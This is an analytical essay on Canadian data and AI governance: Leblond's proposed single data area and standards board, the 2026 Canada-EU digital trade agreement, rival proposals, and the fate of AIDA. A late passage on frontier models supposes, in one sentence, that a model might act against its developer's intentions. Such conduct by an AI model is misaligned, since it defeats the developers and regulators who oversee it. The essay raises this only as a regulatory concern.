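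Even in finance, compliance is uneven. American companies still report under national accounting rules, so the world's largest capital market has never fully adopted one of the standards Leblond cites as a success. Large economies also have more say over the standards. Brummer describes many of the financial bodies as exclusive clubs, traditionally of regulators from wealthy countries, that export their rules to everyone else. Leblond would allocate seats on the executive committee by the size of members' digital economies, adjusted for geographical balance. Canada might get a seat, but many of the countries that he and Aaronson call rule takers would still follow rules set by others.

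### Who would answer for the standards

Leblond's objection that trade panellists are unelected would also apply to the standards board. In the chapter, he treats financial standard-setters' greater distance from political interference as an advantage, although this is close to his complaint about panels.

A panel judges one government's measure after the fact, while the board would publish drafts and hear from consumers, workers and businesses before deciding. National legislatures could still reject its standards, but doing so would become harder as the area grew, because a country that refused would risk losing data from every other member. A panel at least applies a text that governments have signed, whereas the board, which Leblond would set up without a treaty, would keep writing new rules.

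Leblond's proposed board would be more open than a trade panel but no more democratic. In finance, consultation has not settled questions about the accountability of standard-setting bodies. Leblond cites the scholar Maziar Peihani, who finds that the Basel Committee has become more accountable but could do more to involve people outside the financial industry. The foundation behind the accounting board created a monitoring board of public authorities in 2009 to strengthen its public accountability.

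The EU is the closest thing to a working single data area. Leblond told the 2020 seminar that moving data governance above the national level is "in a way what the EU does". EU members have a common data protection law and national authorities to enforce it. The EU also has an elected parliament that helped write the law and a court that can overrule its members, both of which an informal network of regulators would lack.

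### The Canada-EU agreement

By 2025 the United States had abandoned its old policy on data flows, and Leblond was looking to Europe. In their brief to Global Affairs Canada that August, Leblond and Camilleri proposed using a Canada-EU digital trade agreement as the basis for a single digital trade area. Other like-minded countries could join it later, which would reduce the need for more overlapping agreements.

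In 2021 Leblond had written that the solution lay outside trade agreements, but the brief proposes starting with one. It does not mention the International Data Standards Board. Joint committees of Canadians and Europeans would do some of the board's work, meeting perhaps every quarter to deal with trade barriers and develop standards, and reporting each year on the results.

On trade, Leblond and Camilleri recommend common rules on consumers' rights online and a ban on unjustified data localization. They want a shared certification process for cybersecurity products, so that a firm that passes once could sell in both markets. The agreement should also protect source code, with clear exceptions for cases such as fraud or discrimination. Smaller firms would get training in selling across borders and complying with the rules.

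On privacy, they want Canada to align its rules more closely with the GDPR and keep its adequacy status. Without that status, Canadian firms would have to adopt costly compliance mechanisms or risk losing access to European markets, and small firms would suffer most. The brief also calls for strong encryption and for due process when governments seek access to data.

The recommendations share some of the problems Leblond found in earlier treaties. Somebody still has to decide which localization rules are "unjustified", and the brief contains no test for this. A trade agreement also cannot stop the EU from withdrawing Canada's adequacy status. Ottawa would do more to protect that status by passing a new privacy law.

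Canada and the European Union opened negotiations on March 5, 2026, and announced their conclusion on October 30 at a summit in Montreal. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* calls the deal the first such agreement Canada has concluded, and says it aims to preserve the country's ability to regulate in areas including privacy, culture, cybersecurity and national security. The European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes a framework for "trusted cross-border data flows" that prevents unjustified restrictions, along with rules on electronic contracts, spam and deceptive practices. Canada and the EU traded €19.8 billion in digitally delivered services in 2025.

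The agreement is not yet in force. Lawyers are checking the text, and the EU has to translate it into all its languages before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects the text to stay unpublished for months and to resemble the EU's two earlier digital trade agreements. Canada began consulting on its own model agreement in 2022 but never published one, so Geist thinks this European-style text may become the Canadian standard.

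So far there is no sign of common data standards or of a way for other countries to join. If Geist is right about the template, each side will probably keep its own privacy law and promise not to obstruct data flows without good reason. That would help companies, but it would be much closer to the treaties Leblond has criticized than to a single data area. In their *Joint Statement* (2026), issued at the summit, Canada and the European Union also promise to work together on WTO reform and digital trade policy, so they have not given up on the WTO.

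### Rival plans for Canada

Michel Girard, a CIGI fellow who specializes in standards, has a plan similar to Leblond's. His *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (2020) proposes a body that would help create a "single data zone" among countries with similar values. This body would write governance standards on matters such as privacy and ownership, and interoperability standards, which let organizations combine data from different sources. Leblond pays less attention to this technical work, but a right to send data abroad does little good if the recipient's systems cannot use the data.

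Girard suggested that Canada could launch the task force through CUSMA, the CPTPP or its existing trade agreement with the EU. At the time, Leblond wanted to keep data standards out of trade agreements, but by 2025 he favoured a similar starting point. Neither expected much from a global body. Girard (2022) attributes the stalemate over global data standards partly to the rivalry between the United States and China, with the United States disengaging and China gaining influence over the content of the standards.

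The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to Europe as the partner. Its Ottawa affiliate submitted *Comments to Global Affairs Canada Regarding a Possible Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement* to the same consultation as Leblond and Camilleri's brief. In it, ITIF warns that Canada would import European compliance costs along with European rules. ITIF wants Canada to keep PIPEDA's accountability approach, which relies on contracts to ensure a "comparable level of protection" abroad, whereas the EU judges whole countries, which ITIF considers slower and more likely to lead to data localization. It also wants any technical standards to come from industry-led international bodies.

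PIPEDA's approach is a serious alternative to the single data area, because it is meant to make protection follow the data without requiring countries to have the same law. But a contract between two companies does not bind a foreign government, and PIPEDA itself requires companies to tell people that foreign authorities may access their data. Keeping the adequacy test out of the treaty would not free Canadian firms from it either, since the EU would still apply it to personal data leaving Europe. ITIF blames European regulation for the "moribund" state of Europe's digital economy, but it relies heavily on its own earlier reports and does not separate regulation from other possible causes.

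ITIF is more persuasive about Canada's internal divisions. Quebec has a privacy law modelled on the GDPR, with its own adequacy assessments, and Alberta requires additional notices when data leaves the country. ITIF wants Ottawa to override such provincial rules. Leblond's plan would run into the same problem, because Canada could hardly promise common standards to Japan or Europe while its provinces set their own.

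Appleton objects to the timing. In the Balsillie paper, he urged Ottawa to suspend the talks until it had passed its own laws on digital sovereignty and built the institutions to enforce them. Otherwise, he argued, Canada would be negotiating without rules of its own with a power that had spent years writing its rules. He also argued that conflicts between Canada's European and CUSMA obligations could paralyze domestic policy. He proposed passing the laws within twelve months and building the institutions within eighteen, and making trade commitments only after that.

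If the government went ahead anyway, Appleton wanted the EU to recognize Canadian standards as equivalent to its own and Canada to have a clause letting it revise its rules as technology changed. He also asked for exemptions in several areas. The government did go ahead. The areas in which it says it can still regulate overlap with the exemptions he wanted, but do not include algorithms or Indigenous digital rights.

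Leblond and Camilleri share Appleton's frustration that Canada has not updated its privacy law, and the single data area would require each member to have adequate laws and a regulator before it joined. But Appleton wants a Canadian law to preserve the country's freedom to differ from both Europe and the United States, while Leblond wants it to bring Canada closer to its partners. The trilemma implies that Canada would lose some trust or some data flows if it took Appleton's independent approach. Appleton replies that other small countries have succeeded this way, and Estonia is one of his main examples. But Estonia is in the EU and applies the GDPR, so its success better supports sharing rules than writing them alone.

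## Canadian AI policy and international cooperation on AI

AI is rarely the main subject of Leblond's work. CIPS lists 28 of his commentaries on its blog from November 2011 to July 2026, and none has AI in its title. His views on AI policy appear mostly in two documents about trade, a 2022 strategy for Canada and the 2025 brief with Camilleri. In them he discusses how Canadian firms could use AI, how regulators could inspect it and how governments could agree on standards for it, but not the dangers of the most advanced systems.

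At the Canada School of Public Service seminar in 2020, he also said that AI developers tend to use aggregated data that should no longer identify anyone, but that a person who combined several such datasets might be able to work out who was in them. This possibility blurs the line between personal and non-personal data, on which privacy laws depend. He also said that much of the value of data lies in what it shows about groups, so if many people refuse to share theirs, everyone else's may be less useful. This makes individual consent an awkward basis for governing training data. For example, if only some patients agree to share their records, a diagnostic system trained on those records may work poorly for the rest.

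### The 2022 digital trade strategy

Leblond (2022) argued in *A Digital Trade Strategy for Canada* that Canada does less digital trade than its economy could support, and does too much of it with the United States. In 2019, Canada ranked tenth in online sales to consumers, with one percent of the world total, and outside the top ten in online sales between businesses. Among Canadian firms that sold online, 22 percent had customers in the United States and 11 percent in other foreign countries. More than 80 percent of surveyed firms that exported services digitally named the United States as their main market.

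The evidence of dependence is stronger than the evidence of underperformance. The rankings count all online sales, and only about nine percent of sales to consumers cross a border, so they mostly reflect the size of each country's home market. Statistics Canada's first direct count found a surplus in digitally delivered services, with $16.4 billion in exports and $13.2 billion in imports in 2019, so Canada is not obviously failing to export.

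The three parts of Leblond's strategy are digital infrastructure, digital capacity and the removal of trade barriers. On infrastructure, he wanted faster rural internet and cheaper cross-border payments. More than half of rural households lacked internet that met the regulator's minimum speeds, and the federal government had reported spending only 11 percent of the roughly $8 billion it had set aside for rural connections.

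For Leblond, digital capacity meant training workers and helping smaller firms adopt new technology. Fewer than 3 percent of Canadian businesses used AI in 2019, before ChatGPT was released. But when Statistics Canada asked firms why they did not sell online, 74 percent said their products were unsuitable, and only 20 percent cited a lack of skills or high set-up costs. Training may therefore do less for trade than Leblond hoped.

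Under the third pillar, he wanted Canada to keep its EU adequacy status, join DEPA and help create what he now called the International Digital Standards Board, whose standards would go well beyond privacy. He listed AI among the technologies that need common technical and regulatory standards. He also thought his proposed North American Digital Trade Council could help the three countries coordinate how they develop and regulate AI. His reasons were economic, as governments could avoid duplicating one another's work or subsidizing their own firms at their neighbours' expense.

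The Business Council of Canada, which represents the heads of large companies, sponsored the strategy. Its members would gain from fewer trade barriers and from Leblond's recommendation that taxes on digital business not impede trade. But much of the help he proposed would go to small firms, and he had argued for common standards well before the council sponsored the strategy.

### The failure of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

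In June 2022, the federal government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Leblond called it "imperative" that the bill pass that fall, because he expected the European Commission to decide on Canada's adequacy status by the end of the year. He mentioned AIDA only as an addition to the bill and did not evaluate it.

AIDA would have imposed duties according to the risk an AI system posed, with penalties for breaking them. In *AI Regulation Should Not Be a Blank Cheque for Government*, Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau (2023), who also contributed to CIGI, objected that the minister would both write the detailed rules and enforce them. The bill also left important terms undefined, so companies could not tell what their duties would be. Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau wanted an independent regulator with enough money and expert staff.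 The national authorities behind Leblond's standards board would need the same if the board dealt with AI.

AIDA died in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament. It had spent nearly three years in Parliament without producing an enforceable rule, as Stevenson and da Mota point out in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*. The privacy law Leblond wanted was in the same bill and died with it. In March 2026 Canada still had no comprehensive AI law and relied on general laws and rules for particular sectors, according to *Finding the balance* (2026), a commentary by the Canadian law firm Osler.

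Soon after AIDA lapsed, Leblond, Haggart and two other scholars used the University of Ottawa's *Open Letter to the Next Prime Minister of Canada* to call for a royal commission on Canada's future. They were responding mainly to President Trump's return to office. They mention digital transformation once, as one of several pressures on the country, and do not discuss AI. But their complaint that federal and provincial governments coordinate badly applies to AI, because the provinces run much of health care and education, where organizations are starting to use it.

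### AI in the Canada-EU brief

The 2025 brief is more specific about AI. Leblond and Camilleri thought regulators sometimes need to see source code to find out whether a program has harmed people, particularly in health, finance and transportation. They wanted the Canada-EU agreement to define those cases narrowly and in advance, so that companies would know when they might have to disclose their code. They also wanted it to provide legal oversight in case a government abused its access.

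They expected this to be hard for Canada, which lies between the EU, with its risk-based AI Act, and a deregulating United States. They do not explain how exceptions agreed with Europe would fit with CUSMA's source code clause. A Canadian regulator might have a clear right to inspect a German company's program but a weaker right to inspect an American company's.

Developers collect much of their training data through text and data mining, in which software copies and analyzes large numbers of works to find patterns. Leblond and Camilleri also suggested looser rules for its use in academic and non-commercial research, as long as these were compatible with copyright. They wanted careful regulation of commercial uses to protect privacy, competition, consumers and intellectual property.

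The distinction would let a university study a million news articles without negotiating with every publisher, but it would be harder to apply if the university released its dataset and a company used it to train a commercial model. The brief leaves open what careful regulation would require of companies, which train most of the largest models. They might have to pay for licences, or they might only have to leave out works whose owners objected. EU copyright law already takes the second approach. It gives research organizations broad permission to mine works and lets others do so unless the owner has opted out.

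The joint committees that Leblond and Camilleri proposed would also work on AI governance, so that "shared values and standards" guide new technology. Logothetis reports in *Canada, EU expand partnership on AI* that the existing Canada-EU Digital Partnership Council has agreed to speed up AI research and adoption. Jasmin Manseau, a business professor at the University of Ottawa quoted in the article, sees this as a way for Canada to depend less on American technology. But governments can fund research together without agreeing on how to regulate AI. A committee on AI governance would have to settle harder questions, such as which systems need an audit and who may carry it out.

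### "AI for All"

On June 4, 2026, the federal government released AI for All, a national strategy whose themes are trust, opportunity and sovereignty. *Sovereign AI*, a report from the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), assesses the risks to Canadian sovereignty at each layer of the technology, from data and hardware to models and applications. According to RBC, two of the strategy's six pillars aim to end Canada's dependencies.

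The strategy comes closest to Leblond's views on this point, since he warned in 2022 that Canada's digital trade relied too heavily on the United States. The strategy's emphasis on trust also fits the data trilemma. But trust in Leblond's sense depends partly on how other countries treat Canadian data, which a domestic strategy cannot control.

Leblond's most specific requests remain outside the strategy. Replacing Canada's privacy law, giving regulators a treaty right to inspect source code and creating common standards with other countries each require a statute or an international agreement. The Canada-EU agreement, which is still unpublished, may cover source code.

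Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* places the strategy, along with Japan's approach, between Europe's rights-based regulation and the American preference for putting innovation first. Leblond and Camilleri would move Canada closer to Europe, at least on privacy, but they do not recommend copying the AI Act. Stevenson and da Mota would have Canada coordinate its existing rules before writing new ones. Leblond's 2022 strategy proposed a permanent Canadian Digital Policy Council that could help with this coordination. The council would work across departments and with the provinces, and report to the public every year.

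A push for sovereign AI could also conflict with Leblond's proposals. He wants Canada to reduce its dependence by sharing rules with more partners, but a government that wants sovereign AI may try to keep data and computing at home. Lowey (2026) reported in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* that experts at an August 2026 webinar thought Canada did not need to build and own all the technology. France and Germany use American cloud services and AI models but control them through local laws. The experts also thought the strategy's $2.3 billion was too little to make much difference to Canadian-owned infrastructure. ITIF's Ottawa affiliate, which opposes European-style regulation, hosted the event. Local laws can govern how an American cloud company handles Canadian data, but the company is still subject to American court orders.

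Government purchasing may matter as much as infrastructure. Desai told the 2020 seminar that Magnet Forensics was doing none of its strategic AI work with Canadian police, despite more than two years of talks with the federal government. A foreign competitor had bypassed official procurement and given its software to users for free. CUSMA exempts government contracts, so Canada is free to address this.

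Regulation is more exposed to American pressure. RBC warns that others increasingly treat AI regulation as an obstacle to commerce. American industry groups have already complained about Canada's online news and streaming laws, and a future Canadian AI law could draw similar objections even if no treaty forbids it.

### Extending the data area to AI

Leblond designed the single data area to govern data, so extending it to AI goes beyond his argument, though the connection is clear enough. Aaronson complains in CIGI's *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI* (2024) that data governance and AI governance are disconnected, even though AI cannot exist without data.

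Training data would fit the area best. Common standards could establish what consent developers need and what records they must keep of their data's sources. Hospitals in Ottawa and Osaka could then contribute scans to the same diagnostic system under one set of rules. Leblond and Camilleri also want shared certification for cybersecurity products. Members could extend it to software that screens job applicants, so that a company would need only one bias audit. Members would first have to agree on what counts as bias, which may be as difficult as agreeing on what counts as consent.

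Enforcement would be weaker for AI models than for data. The board's main sanction, a restriction on data transfers, would hurt a company that needs a constant supply of foreign data, but a developer can keep using a model after the supply stops. Deleting the original records would not remove what the model had learned from them. Members could keep such models out of their markets, but that trade restriction could bring back the trade law disputes Leblond wanted to avoid.

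Frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, can pose safety risks even if their developers obtained all the training data lawfully. Someone might use such a model to carry out a cyberattack, or the model might act against its developer's intentions. A privacy regulator can check consent by looking at a company's records, but inspectors checking a safety claim might need to test unreleased models and find out how much computing power a developer is using. Companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep such information secret, and few data protection authorities have the expertise to interpret it. National financial supervisors already had powers over banks when they began setting standards together, whereas Canada has yet to create an equivalent regulator for AI.

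Membership is also a bigger problem for AI safety than for a data area. Mark Schaan, the federal official who moderated the 2020 seminar, asked whether one bad actor could spoil a data area, much as smoke drifts into the non-smoking section of a restaurant. Members could partly protect themselves by not sending data to that country, but this would not protect them from a dangerous model developed elsewhere.

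The United States and China are essential to frontier AI safety because their companies develop most of the leading models. But they increasingly promote different approaches to governing AI, as Zhang argues in *AI Competition Is Becoming a Competition Over Governance*. They are also in dispute over access to models and over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Leblond's proposed area is for like-minded countries, and he expected even that to take years to create. Aaronson told the seminar that she saw no international consensus on data.

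A narrower agreement on AI safety might still be possible, because governments that disagree about privacy can want to prevent the same accident. The securities regulators' agreement on fraud worked this way. But those regulators could vet a new member by reading its laws, and reading a country's AI laws would not show whether its developers were following them.
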